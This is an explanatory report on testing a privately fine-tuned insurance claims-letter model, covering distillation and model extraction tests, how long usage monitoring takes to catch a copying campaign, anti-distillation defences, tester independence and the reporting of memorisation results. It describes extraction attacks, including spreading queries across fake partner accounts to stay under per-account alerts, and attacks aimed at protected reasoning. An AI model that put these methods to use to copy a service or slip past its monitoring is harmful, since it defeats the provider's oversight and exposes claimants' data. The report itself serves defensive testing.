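The harm done by distillation is also uncertain. Anthropic mainly objects that the copies lack the original's safeguards, which could make them dangerous in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Sokhansanj replies that nobody knows how much distillation contributes to dangerous abilities in these areas. DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges of the three companies Anthropic counted, yet its models are among China's strongest.

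Sokhansanj discusses *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a US appeals court allowed a trade secret claim over the mass copying of online life insurance quotes. That case involved a proprietary database and allegedly copied software, so it may not help a company whose model has only answered questions. The insurer would do better to state in its contracts whether partners may train models on the letters they receive. Otherwise, a partner that tunes a small model on its own correspondence can't tell whether this is allowed, and the testers don't know what the monitoring should catch.

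### How good a copy is

Testers can check directly whether a model can be copied by trying to copy it. They send claims to the service, collect the letters it returns, train another model (the student) on them, and compare the student with the original on new claims.

Carlini and colleagues distinguish two goals for a copy: accuracy, which means performing as well as the original in some area, and fidelity, which means giving nearly the same output for every input, including the original's mistakes. Accuracy is enough for a competitor who wants to draft letters, but an attacker who wants to study the copy to prepare a membership inference attack needs something closer to fidelity. The insurer is mainly worried about competitors, so its testers measure accuracy.

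*Caliber* (2026), which proposes a defence for services that return scores, notes that a pretrained student's accuracy mostly reflects what it already knew. It therefore measures the student's gain over its own starting point. The insurer can express this gain as a share of the gap that the student had to close:

share of gap closed = (copy − starting model) / (original − starting model)

Suppose reviewers find 80% of the original model's letters usable, but only 50% of the base model's. The testers train copies on different numbers of answers and get the following results.

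| Queries | Usable letters | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 59% | 30% |
| 5,000 | 68% | 60% |
| 20,000 | 74% | 80% |
| 100,000 | 77% | 90% |

With 20,000 queries, the copy reaches 93% of the original's performance. The 80% in the last column better measures how much the copy gained from the service, because the freely available base model reaches 63% without any queries. The 95% interval for that 80% runs from about 64% to 96% if reviewers judge 500 letters from each model, and narrows to about 73% to 87% with one letter for each of the 3,000 held-back files.

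A test of copying needs a control, as a test of data extraction does. The partner firms could train a student model on the insurer's letters in their archives without sending any queries. If 70% of that model's letters were usable, the 20,000 queries would have added only four percentage points.

At an assumed price of five cents a query, 20,000 queries cost $1,000. One firm would need 40 days to send them within its allowance, while all 40 firms together could send them in a day. The attacker must also write or find suitable claims and train the student model, which may cost more than the queries.

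These figures apply only to the attacker the testers assumed. Libon and colleagues propose describing that attacker by a query budget, a data budget and an interface profile. The query budget is the total number of requests, and the data budget is the number of different prompts available. A partner firm might have 182,500 queries a year but only 3,000 real claims to ask about, so it could request many versions of each letter. The interface profile records what a user can send, how the provider processes it and what comes back. Libon and colleagues treat the attacker's own computing as free because the provider can't limit it. This is sensible for comparing defences, but it understates the attacker's total cost.

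The copy may contain claimants' details from the answers it was trained on, so the testers should delete both the copy and the answers when they finish.

### How long the monitoring takes

Every useful answer can help to train a student model, so no change to the original model can make its abilities impossible to copy. Whether a copier can collect enough answers depends on the provider's usage limits, its monitoring and how quickly someone acts on an alert. A realistic exercise has to test these too, which it can't do if the people who watch the traffic know about the test in advance.

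The insurer's testers set up four accounts that look like new partner firms, each using its full allowance of 500 queries a day. They record when the first alert appears, when the insurer closes the accounts, and how many answers the service has given by each point. The monitoring checks each firm separately and raises no alert, because no account exceeds its limit. On day 7, an employee becomes suspicious after seeing a weekly report on total volume, and the insurer closes the accounts at the end of day 10.

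Reports should give the number of answers the testers obtained alongside the detection time. "Detected within a week" would look good on its own, even though the testers had 20,000 answers by day 10, enough to close 80% of the gap. If an alarm on combined volume had led the insurer to close the accounts after three days, the testers would have had only 6,000 answers, but their copy would still have closed a little over 60% of the gap. Faster detection helps less than the saving in days suggests because the student learns most from the first few thousand answers.

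OpenAI stopped the campaign 27 days after the first known activity. That interval doesn't show how long its monitoring took to raise an alarm, because companies often find early activity only when they look back through their logs.

Testers should also run any new alarm on past traffic to see how often it would have flagged honest firms. With 40 firms, there are 2,080 firm-weeks in a year, so an alarm that wrongly flags 1% of them produces about 21 false alerts a year. If one firm tries to copy the model that year and the alarm catches it once, about one alert in 22 is correct. That many false alerts is manageable if an employee phones the firm, but not if the system blocks accounts automatically.

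### What defences cost honest users

Defences that change a model's answers can make those answers less useful to paying users. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested such defences on Qwen3-14B, an open model, and measured both the protection against copying and the harm to users. Removing the written reasoning from the model's answers cut its own accuracy in mathematics from 78.4% to 12.6%. Limiting answers to 1,024 tokens harmed users very little but gave almost no protection. None of the defences tested gave strong protection with little harm to users.

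Some research defences get better results under favourable assumptions. Antidistillation sampling, for example, changes how a model chooses its words so that its answers become worse training material. Libon and colleagues report that it reduces a student model's accuracy by about 40% when the original loses about 20%. But giving the attacker slightly more realistic abilities was enough to reverse their assessment of the defence. With *Caliber*, another defence, two students that had sent 12,042 queries ended up 0.4 and 1.3 points below their starting accuracy at one setting, though its developers caution that the smaller differences between settings may be due to chance.

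OpenAI has concentrated on protecting its models' reasoning. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes defences that combine model training, safeguards on individual requests, detection of campaigns and enforcement. *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese-language report by 新智元, gives the results of a test in which six AI models tried to obtain protected reasoning.

| Reasoning targeted | Success rate against GPT-6 Astra | Success rate against GPT-6.2 Astra |
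|---|---|---|
| From an earlier turn in the conversation | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current turn | 22.9% | 0.9% |

This is a large improvement against those attacks, but it measures access to reasoning, not the quality of a copy. OpenAI tested copy quality separately by training one student model on exact reasoning and another on summaries and final answers. The first student generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks. After some further training by reinforcement learning (practice with rewards for good results), it kept its lead when both students could reason at length, but fell behind when they had little room to reason. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found more generally that some defences that look effective straight after distillation fail once the copier trains the student further.

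Hiding reasoning has a drawback even if the answers stay just as good. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need them to notice when an automated process is going wrong. This matters less for the insurer, whose employees and brokers can read a draft letter before anyone sends it.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says that early evidence from real traffic points to a reduction of about 90 to 99% in the data that distillers collect. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that extracted reasoning tokens are "10 to 100 times lower", which is the same range. These figures can cover only the campaigns that Anthropic knows about. Even a 99% cut could leave a useful amount of data,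 since 1% of 16 million exchanges is 160,000, roughly the number Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. 新智元 also reports that OpenAI bans thousands to tens of thousands of coordinated accounts a week, but a count of bans doesn't show how many honest users lost access or how many campaigns went unnoticed.

NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This may be tolerable for a chatbot, but the insurer's false alerts would result in real claimants getting wrong letters without the broker knowing. A limit on combined volume, followed by a phone call, would disrupt honest firms much less. A patient competitor could still build a fairly good copy, but the insurer can choose to accept that loss, whereas claimants have no choice about receiving wrong letters.

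## Who should run the tests

Testers need real claims letters to check whether the insurer's model has memorised any. Most of the people who already have the letters built the model, and a bad result would delay their project. The insurer has five options.

| Tester | Access to training data | Skill | Cost | Tends to miss | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team that built the model | Full | Knows the model and data well, the attacks less so | Lowest | Anything it assumes it has already dealt with | Head of the project |
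| Separate internal red team | On request | Strong on attacks, often weaker on statistics | Moderate | Small leaks that only show up across thousands of records | Head of security |
| Internal validation or risk function | Usually full | Strong on statistics, often weaker on attacks | Moderate | New attacks, and ways round the service's limits | Chief risk officer |
| Hired outside firm | Whatever the contract allows | Varies widely | Highest fees | Whatever the client left out of the scope | The client |
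| Researchers or public bodies | Usually none | Often the best at new attacks | Low fees, unpredictable timing | Risks specific to one organisation's records | Their institution, funder or government |

The data scientists who fine-tuned the model could start testing almost immediately. They have the training script, so they can train each reference model for a membership inference test by rerunning it on a different half of the letters. But they share assumptions about the model, which is a bigger worry than dishonesty. If they believe their clean-up script removed every bank account number before training, they are unlikely to spend a week looking for one. They also have little reason to strengthen an attack that has found nothing.

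An internal red team has no such attachment to the model. But many security testers trained on networks, where finding one way in is a complete result, so they may stop at the first leaked letter. A membership inference test requires scoring thousands of letters and controls before it gives any result. Model extraction suits a red team better because it involves setting up plausible accounts and avoiding detection.

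Large insurers usually have a team that validates pricing models before anyone relies on them. Its staff understand control groups and confidence intervals, and they work outside the project. They usually check whether a model is wrong, not whether someone could attack it, so they may need help from the red team.

An outside firm may have tested dozens of models and gains nothing from the project's success, but it wants the next contract. The client also writes the scope, and if it orders "AI red teaming" without naming the threats, the firm may test only for prompt abuse. Before hiring a firm, the insurer could ask what share of planted records the firm's attacks found in earlier work.

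Researchers discovered many of the attacks that testers now use, including the one by Carlini and colleagues that recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models. But a new attack is easier to publish than a careful test that found no leak of one insurer's letters, so the insurer can't count on researchers to volunteer. Public bodies can have more power than researchers over a release. Findata, for example, decides whether a model may leave its secure environment.

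### Why outsiders struggle with these threats

The strongest tests for memorisation need the right answers as well as the model. A prefix test needs the true continuation of each letter, a model inversion test needs each claimant's real diagnosis, and LiRA needs the training letters, the controls and a way to repeat the training. But a model extraction test needs only a login, because that is all the competitor whom the tester imitates would have.

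An outside firm without the insurer's training letters can still look for leaks, but will probably underestimate them. In the fine-tuning experiment that Brännvall and colleagues cite, attackers with data from a different source identified only about a quarter as many training records as attackers with data from the same source as the training data. Suppose a strong attack could identify 2% of the letters, when the pass level is 1%. If using other data weakened the firm's attack by the same proportion, the firm would identify about 0.5% and pass the model.

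Academic researchers who lack access to a model's training data often study models whose data is public, such as OLMo 2 and Comma, or texts that are almost certain to be in the data, such as *Harry Potter*. Neither approach works for an insurer's private files.

The insurer can't simply send the letters to a tester, because they contain diagnoses, which European data protection law treats as especially sensitive. A hired firm can handle them under a written contract, but it must then act only on the insurer's instructions, which is awkward for a tester who is supposed to choose the attacks. The insurer and the firm could solve this by agreeing on a test protocol first and using it as the instructions. University researchers with their own aims are harder to accommodate, since they would need their own legal grounds for using the letters.

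### The case for testing in-house

Insiders can often measure memorisation better. Google's memorisation tests for Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 used samples of its own training data, which outsiders did not have. Insiders also know which claimants have long correspondence and which letters are standard text. They can use the results to fix the model, and testing in-house doesn't create another place from which real letters could leak.

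Speed matters too, because the insurer may fine-tune several versions before one passes. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), the EU's voluntary code for developers of the most capable models, gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Five 20-day rounds would take 100 business days. Insiders with a working test could check each version as it appeared.

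In-house testing is weakest in how testers choose attacks, decide when to stop and select results to report. An outsider can check all three without holding 200,000 letters, but independence alone can't make up for a weak attack. If the insurer can afford only one arrangement, its validation function should run the tests and an outsider should check them.

### Outsiders write the protocol

Brännvall and colleagues distinguish a test method, which experts can validate in advance, from a measurement, which is the result of applying the method to a particular model. An outside firm can therefore take charge of the method and leave the measurement to insiders.

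1. The firm supplies the attack code and the rule for setting the threshold.
2. The insurer sends the firm digital fingerprints of the model file and the list of letters. Any later change to either would produce a different fingerprint.
3. The firm draws a random number that determines which 10,000 training letters the insurer will test.
4. The validation function runs the code on those letters and the 10,000 controls, and returns 20,000 scores without any text.
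5. The firm calculates the true and false positive rates and writes up the result.

The order matters because it stops the insurer from choosing convenient letters or swapping the model after seeing the sample.

Insiders could still distort the results by altering a few scores. The insurer's membership inference test flagged 50 of 10,000 training letters, so hiding 40 of those flags would mean changing only 0.4% of the training scores. If someone from the firm watched the insurer rescore 200 training letters chosen at random, they would have about a 55% chance of catching at least one altered score. Rescoring 720 letters would raise that chance to about 95%, and this larger check takes little work if the insurer has kept the reference models.

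### Outsiders work inside a secure environment

Brännvall and colleagues describe a secure processing environment in which visitors work in defined roles, the environment's operator logs their activity, and nothing leaves without passing a review called an airlock. In one of their scenarios, a company trains a model on a telecom operator's data inside such an environment. Before the model leaves, testers attack it using the data that is still there. The insurer could bring an outside firm into its own training environment on similar terms, so the firm could use real letters without taking copies away.

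The controls that protect the letters can also weaken the test. The operator decides how much computing power visitors receive, and providing enough for only eight reference models instead of 64 could hide much of the leakage. Visitors can't import outside data without permission, which could prevent them from imitating a partner firm with its own archive. Whoever runs the airlock could also withhold an embarrassing result by citing confidentiality. The insurer should agree on computing power and imports before the visit, and nobody from the build team should review the outgoing files.

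### Outsiders plant canaries

An independent party can also plant canaries without telling the builders. The outside firm would write the 400 fictitious claims letters. The insurer's records manager would then add 200 to the training files and 200 to the held-back files before the data scientists received either set. The data scientists would later score every training letter and every control and give the scores to the firm, which would look up its own 400.

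If the attack flagged 120 of the 200 planted letters, the firm could estimate that the attack finds roughly 53–67% of such letters, without seeing any real ones. If it flagged 12 of only 20, the range would be 39–78%. The firm could also score its own letters on the model intended for release to confirm that the insurer had tested the right file.

Keeping the secret is difficult. A fictitious claimant has no payment record, so anyone who compares the letters with the claims system will notice. The records manager also has to keep the fictitious files away from the staff who pay claims. A good result for the canaries covers only the attack that produced the scores, so the firm would still have to check that the team ran the other planned tests.

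### What unpublished material can change

Work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows how inside access can change an outsider's judgement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, assessed Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against human intentions. The review concerned misalignment, not memorisation.

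The reviewers used Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Access to the internal version therefore changed their view of the monitoring more than their view of the overall risk. This matters for an organisation like the insurer, which might rely on monitoring to make a query service acceptable. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither.

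METR has also twice reviewed Anthropic's claims about the danger of AI automating research. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on unpublished material, found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the August report and drew on extensive private data. METR agreed in this second review that the risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

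On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Three weeks later, METR published its review of the August report's claims about automated research. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto its conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings. In the same article, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

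Redactions can leave readers with little to check. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe which important evidence it had to leave out, but readers have to trust METR's reading of that evidence.

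The insurer could give its outside firm the same right to disclose any redactions and whether the conclusions depended on them. Removing claimants' names from a published summary is easy to justify, but removing the number of leaked letters would be much harder to defend.

### What the EU code requires

The EU code of practice covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, so the insurer's letter-drafting model is almost certainly outside it. Under Appendix 3.5, companies that sign the code must have qualified independent external evaluators test for each systemic risk, in addition to testing in-house. They can skip the external tests if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. In the second case, they must take the extra uncertainty into account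 when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

Samwald and colleagues consider evaluators independent if they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and reach their conclusions free from its control. They don't set a limit on fees, so it is unclear how much paid work would make an evaluator dependent. They also say that evaluators should receive adequate access, which can include raw model outputs and relevant training data, and that the company may not store or analyse their test runs without permission. A good membership inference test needs nearly the same conditions.

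The code nevertheless barely reaches memorisation or inversion. It names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Privacy and personal data appear only among the examples of other risks to consider. The rule on external evaluators would apply to memorisation only after a company had identified it as a systemic risk.

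The code's separate rules on security assurance call for independent external security reviews if a company's own expertise is inadequate. They also call for frequent red teaming to check network and physical access. The code's closest provisions to model extraction are its measures for unreleased weights, which include limits on the rate of output. None of these security rules requires a check on whether a model reproduces training data.

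### What NIST's control catalogue requires

NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue treats independence as an optional addition to ordinary penetration testing, which is covered by control CA-8. The enhancement CA-8(1) calls for a tester with no conflict of interest in the system's development, operation or management. An internal team can meet that standard. Another enhancement, CA-8(2), covers red-team exercises.

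SA-11 covers testing by the developer. Under SA-11(3), an independent party verifies the developer's test plan and the resulting evidence. The organisation makes sure this party has enough information or the authority to obtain it. This arrangement is close to having an outside firm write the protocol and check the scores.

These controls don't mention memorisation or inversion, and NIST's January outline for AI adds only the name of the penetration testing control. An organisation that wants CA-8(1) to cover model-layer threats therefore has to list them in its own test plan.

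### What bank regulators require

The US guidance SR 11-7, issued in 2011, made independent model validation standard practice at large banks. It called for validation by people who had not developed the model, did not use it and had no stake in the result. It also called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the knowledge to find faults and enough influence to get them corrected. It allowed developers and users to do some of the validation work, which they might be best placed to do, provided that someone independent reviewed it critically.

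On 17 April 2026, regulators replaced that guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces the same guidance to national banks. The new text is not binding. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the third regulator involved, said that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", as quoted in regreport.info's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026).

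The replacement also excludes the kind of model the insurer has built. According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, the new guidance does not cover generative AI or agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), but still applies to other AI models. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reports that the regulators plan to request information about the excluded systems.

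SR 11-7 was poorly suited to model-layer threats, because it defined model risk as harm from decisions based on incorrect or misused outputs. A credit model can lead to good decisions and still reveal who was in its training data. The insurer can adopt SR 11-7's separation between model builders and validators, but it has to add the attack tests itself.

### Legal protection for outside researchers

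Researchers who test a model without an invitation take a legal risk because their tests resemble attacks. A hundred thousand queries from fake accounts look like model extraction no matter who sends them, and successful data extraction can give a researcher a stranger's medical details. Carlini and colleagues avoided some of this risk by getting OpenAI's approval before recovering parameters from its models.

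Researchers who run these tests have only partial legal protection. In 2022, the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring computer-hacking charges over good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account, and memorised data may not count as a security flaw. In the United Kingdom, the Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence to re-identify people in de-identified data without permission from the organisation responsible for the data. People who test the de-identification in the public interest and promptly report what they find have a defence. It is unclear how that law applies to a model's weights.

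Signatories to the EU code promise not to retaliate against the independent evaluators they give access to after release, as long as the evaluators meet conditions on matters such as confidential user data and disclosure. Samwald and colleagues also call for secure channels for outsiders to report security problems. Neither provision helps someone testing the insurer's model, because the insurer has not signed the code.

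The insurer can offer its own protection in a written authorisation. In it, the insurer should name the accounts, the permitted attacks and the number of queries, and promise not to take legal action against researchers who keep to those terms. In return, the researchers would report leaks promptly, delete personal data once the insurer had confirmed the leaks, and wait for an agreed period before publishing. The authorisation would bind only the insurer, so a claimant could still complain about a paper that printed a real diagnosis. Researchers should therefore publish counts and redacted examples.

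### Questions for judging independence

Whether testers are employees or outsiders is only a rough guide to how independent they are. Five questions give a better idea.

1. Who chose the tests? An outside firm that runs only the attacks suggested by the build team is less independent than an internal validation function that draws up its own list. The insurer should keep a record of any attack that someone proposed and someone else removed.

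2. Who pays, and in what form? METR is funded by donations, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that it takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies shaped the process. A firm that hopes for more work from the insurer has a similar reason to be agreeable. Paying the full fee whatever the result removes only part of that pressure.

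3. Who sees failed tests? If results go first to the head of the project, the build team can retrain the model and present only the version that passed. The outside firm should send every result to the risk owner at the same time as the build team, including results for abandoned versions.

4. Who may publish? Most of the insurer's results will stay private, which is reasonable for a report that describes how to recover claimants' details. The partner firms should still receive a summary that the testers have approved, and the testers should be free to object publicly if the insurer misrepresents their findings.

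5. Who can stop a release? The testers don't need that power, but they do need direct access to the person who has it. At the insurer, that is the chief risk officer. If the firm can reach the chief risk officer only through the head of the project, the person with most to lose from a delay controls what the chief risk officer hears.

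## Recording the results

The chief risk officer and the partner firms didn't watch the tests, so they have to judge the insurer's model from what the testers wrote down. If a data protection authority asks about the tests three years from now, it will have to do the same. A result such as "60 of 10,000 passages reproduced" means little to these readers without the prompts, the controls and the model version, and a result of zero is even easier to misread.

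### What European data protection rules ask for

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to document how they process personal data, and that includes training a model on it. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, or EDPB (2024), describes what a national authority should ideally find in the file when an organisation claims that its model is anonymous:

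- any data protection impact assessment, or the decision that none was necessary
- advice from the organisation's data protection officer
- the measures taken during design to make identification less likely, with the threat model behind them
- the measures taken at every later stage
- evidence that the model resists attacks, including the test results and reports on who tested it, when, how and to what extent
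- what the organisation told the model's users, or the people in the data, about the remaining risks

If an authority can't confirm from this material that the measures worked, it may conclude that the organisation has failed in its duty of accountability. Poor records can cause legal trouble even if the model leaks nothing. The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation add that organisations should document their testing and keep the records after anonymisation is complete.

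The insurer can't call the first version of its model anonymous, because the Opinion requires the likelihood of obtaining personal data to be insignificant for every person in the training data. The duty to document still applies. The draft guidelines also warn against words like "anonymous" and "de-identified" when people are still identifiable, so the insurer should keep those words out of its summary for the partner firms.

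Brännvall and colleagues point out that neither document explains what a test report must contain for someone else to assess the results. They propose their own list, which covers most of the entries below.

### What goes into the report

The insurer's report on its first data extraction test could be as short as this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Letter model, version 1, with the digital fingerprint of the weight file |
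| Form of release | Weights sent to 40 partner firms |
| Assumed attacker | Has the weights, unlimited queries and the 50 tokens before each tested passage |
| Testers | Internal validation function; an outside firm checked the scores |
| Protocol fixed in advance | 50-token prefixes and suffixes, greedy decoding, exact matches |
| Sample | One random passage from each of 10,000 training letters, out of 200,000 |
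| Controls | One random passage from each of 10,000 letters in files kept out of training |
| Result with uncertainty | 60 matches against 10 among the controls; an excess equal to about 1,000 letters (670 to 1,330) |
| Most exposed records | The 60 matches, read one by one; list held separately |
| Validation of the method | None yet, so nobody knows what share of memorised letters the test misses |
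| Not tested | The query service, longer prefixes, approximate matches, account numbers on their own, the base model's original training data |
| Conditions for retesting | Retraining, a different form of release, a stronger published attack, or a breach that puts claims letters in outsiders' hands |

A version number may not identify what the testers attacked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety report published with a new model, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights but different safeguards, so each section states which one Anthropic evaluated. The insurer similarly needs to record which filters were active in each test, because its query service may run the same model file that it tested for weight release.

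Reports also need a record of corrections. The dated change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that OpenAI revised its results on a health benchmark 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the original evaluation. If the insurer found such a mistake after the chief risk officer had signed off, an unrecorded correction would hide that the decision was based on a wrong number.

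Brännvall and colleagues want the report to cover every round of testing, so that nobody mistakes the final round for the only one. Suppose a model that should fail has a one in five chance of passing by luck. If the insurer retrains and retests it five times without improving it, the chance of at least one pass is 67%. A reader who sees only the passing round can't allow for this.

They also suggest including the results of comparison attacks. If the main attack does no better than a very simple one, something may be wrong with it. If an attack with unrealistically good information does far better, a well-informed attacker might too. For a membership inference test, the report can show how much a flag should change an attacker's estimate of the chance that a record was in the training data. In the insurer's test, for example, a flag raises a 10% estimate to 36%.

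The entry for the most exposed records matters long after the release. A claimant might ask the insurer to erase her data after the partner firms have received the weights and the insurer has deleted the training files. Nobody can then repeat the test for her letters, and an average over 10,000 letters is very weak evidence of how exposed hers are.

Brännvall and colleagues would require a report even when the assessor stops after a low-effort screening. The report would set out the documents and indicators behind the decision to stop.

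### How to report a zero

The insurer's data scientists trace many of the 60 matches to duplicated text. Claims handlers often pasted earlier letters into later ones, so the model had trained on the same sentences several times. The team removes the pasted copies, leaving one copy of each of the 200,000 letters. It also moves the standard paragraphs into a template to keep them out of the training data. It then retrains the model. The validation function draws 10,000 new passages from the cleaned letters, and the model reproduces none of them.

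"No memorisation found" would be a poor summary. If the model would reproduce a share q of all such passages, the chance of seeing no match in n random passages is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 10,000 passages, the bound is about 0.03%. For 200,000 letters at one passage per letter, that is up to about 60 letters, which could belong to 60 different claimants. The same formula gives 0.3% for a test of 1,000 records, so a zero from a small sample is much weaker evidence.

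The bound covers only this test, which used one kind of prompt and counted only exact matches. The EDPB's Opinion treats a successful test as evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covered. If a better attack could recover ten times as many letters, up to about 600 would be at risk. A letter also has room for about eight separate 50-token suffixes, so 0.03% of all the passages would be about 480.

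The testers must also check that the test still works. In the first round, 10 of the 10,000 controls matched, probably because of standard wording. If the new model still reproduced standard wording at that rate, the chance of no match in 10,000 training passages would be about one in 22,000. Moving the standard paragraphs to a template could explain the lack of matches, but so could a broken script. The testers therefore rerun the script on the old model, which reproduces all 60 known passages.

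The insurer could state the result like this:

> The retrained model reproduced none of 10,000 random 50-token passages from its training letters when given the preceding 50 tokens. We are 95% confident that it would reproduce fewer than 0.03% of such passages in this test. If we tested one passage from each of the 200,000 letters, that would be fewer than about 60 passages. We did not test longer prompts, approximate matches or account numbers on their own.

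When a pass level exists, Brännvall and colleagues recommend comparing it with the upper bound instead of the estimate. This cautious rule rejects some models that are good enough. The insurer's membership inference result for the first version would still pass, because its one-sided 95% upper bound of about 0.63% is below the 1% pass level.

The insurer can remove the sampling uncertainty by having the testers run every passage in all 200,000 letters, which is feasible because greedy decoding needs only one short output per passage. A result of zero would then mean that this attack recovers nothing from those letters, though other attacks still might.

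### A finding record

The test report describes the whole exercise, while a finding record tracks one problem until somebody has fixed or accepted it. Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to check whether a fix has created new problems, so the retest below covers more than the original leak.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | The model reproduces passages from claimants' letters |
| Model and release | Version 1, tested as weights |
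| Evidence | 60 of 10,000 training passages reproduced word for word, against 10 of 10,000 controls. 14 of the 60 reveal a named claimant's diagnosis or settlement sum; none contains a bank account number |
| Estimated extent | About 1,000 letters, of which about 280 (150 to 470) reveal such details |
| Severity | High for weight release; provisionally high for the query service, which is untested |
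| How rated | Health data about named people; each passage came out at the first attempt; partner firms may hold the openings in their archives; nobody can recall the weights |
| Risk owner | Head of claims |
| Fix | Lead data scientist removes duplicated text and retrains |
| Deadline | 30 days, and before any release |
| Retest | Validation function repeats the 60 known matches, tests 10,000 new passages, and repeats the membership inference test |
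| Result so far | 0 of 60 and 0 of 10,000; upper bound 0.03%, or about 60 letters |
| Status | Open until the membership inference results arrive and the head of claims decides on the remaining risk |

Repeating the 60 known matches shows whether the fix removed the leaks that the testers had already found. It can't support an estimate for the other letters, because the data scientists knew which passages to look at. That estimate can be based on the 10,000 new passages, which were sampled at random.

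The record names one person responsible for the fix and another responsible for deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The lead data scientist can report that retraining is complete, but the head of claims has to decide whether a possible 60 letters is tolerable.

### Why severity scales for software flaws fit badly

Security teams usually rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. CVSS works well for a flaw such as a login page that accepts any password, because the attack works every time and for every account, and an update removes the flaw.

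Data extraction may succeed only once in a thousand attempts, in which case an attacker needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of success. CVSS has only two levels for attack complexity, and neither describes an easy attack that has to be repeated this many times. A severity rating should state both the number of queries and the chance of success, as the definition of memorisation in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* does.

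The measured rate also depends on the testers' choices. Melis and colleagues tested Pythia 12B on the Enron emails, a public collection of company correspondence, using several definitions of a match. A rule that tolerated small edits gave a higher rate than one that looked for the exact continuation inside the output. With random sampling, counting passages that have more than a 1% chance of being generated can also give a higher number than counting only those above 50%. The finding record should therefore name the match rule, the decoding method and any cut-off. For approximate matches, it should also include the threshold that Cooper and colleagues require, which is calculated on text from outside the training data.

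CVSS is just as coarse about harm, with only three levels for loss of confidentiality (none, low and high). A model that leaks one medical letter could get the same rating as a model that leaks a thousand. Testers can also rarely declare a leak gone after retraining, whereas they might after an update to a login page, so the insurer's fix leaves it with an upper bound on the remaining leakage.

A written rule based on a few separate facts would work better: what leaks, how many people it concerns, how many queries the attack takes, what the attacker already knows, and whether the insurer can withdraw the model. The insurer might rate a finding as high if one partner firm could recover a claimant's health or bank details within a year's query allowance. Someone who has the weights has no query limit, so any realistic recovery of such details would count as high. The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary,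 but readers can see them and disagree.

An organisation whose tracking software requires a CVSS score can enter one and put these facts in the description, but nobody should use that score to rank a memorised letter against a faulty login page.

### Who may read the report

A report on data extraction can easily leak the data again. If the testers paste the 14 revealing passages into it as evidence, everyone who receives the report can read those claimants' diagnoses. The finding record should refer to passages by number, and the text should stay in the training environment. The list of most exposed letters needs similar protection, because an attacker could use it to choose which claimants to target first.

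The insurer has to keep its documentation but delete the raw outputs by the date set in the scope. It can do both by keeping the code, scores, passage numbers and file fingerprints. But a later reviewer then can't check whether the testers were right to call 46 of the 60 matches harmless. It would help to have a second person read all 60 before the deletion and to record how often the two readers disagreed.

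Publishing the method can also help attackers, though how much depends on the method. Prefix tests are already public, so naming one helps them very little. But if a newly discovered prompt gets past the insurer's filter, the insurer should fix the filter before anyone outside sees the prompt. If 40 firms already have the weights, the insurer can't fix their copies, and publishing early could do lasting damage. The summary for the partner firms can still state the type of attack, the number of queries and the results, which the firms need to tell a strong test from a weak one.

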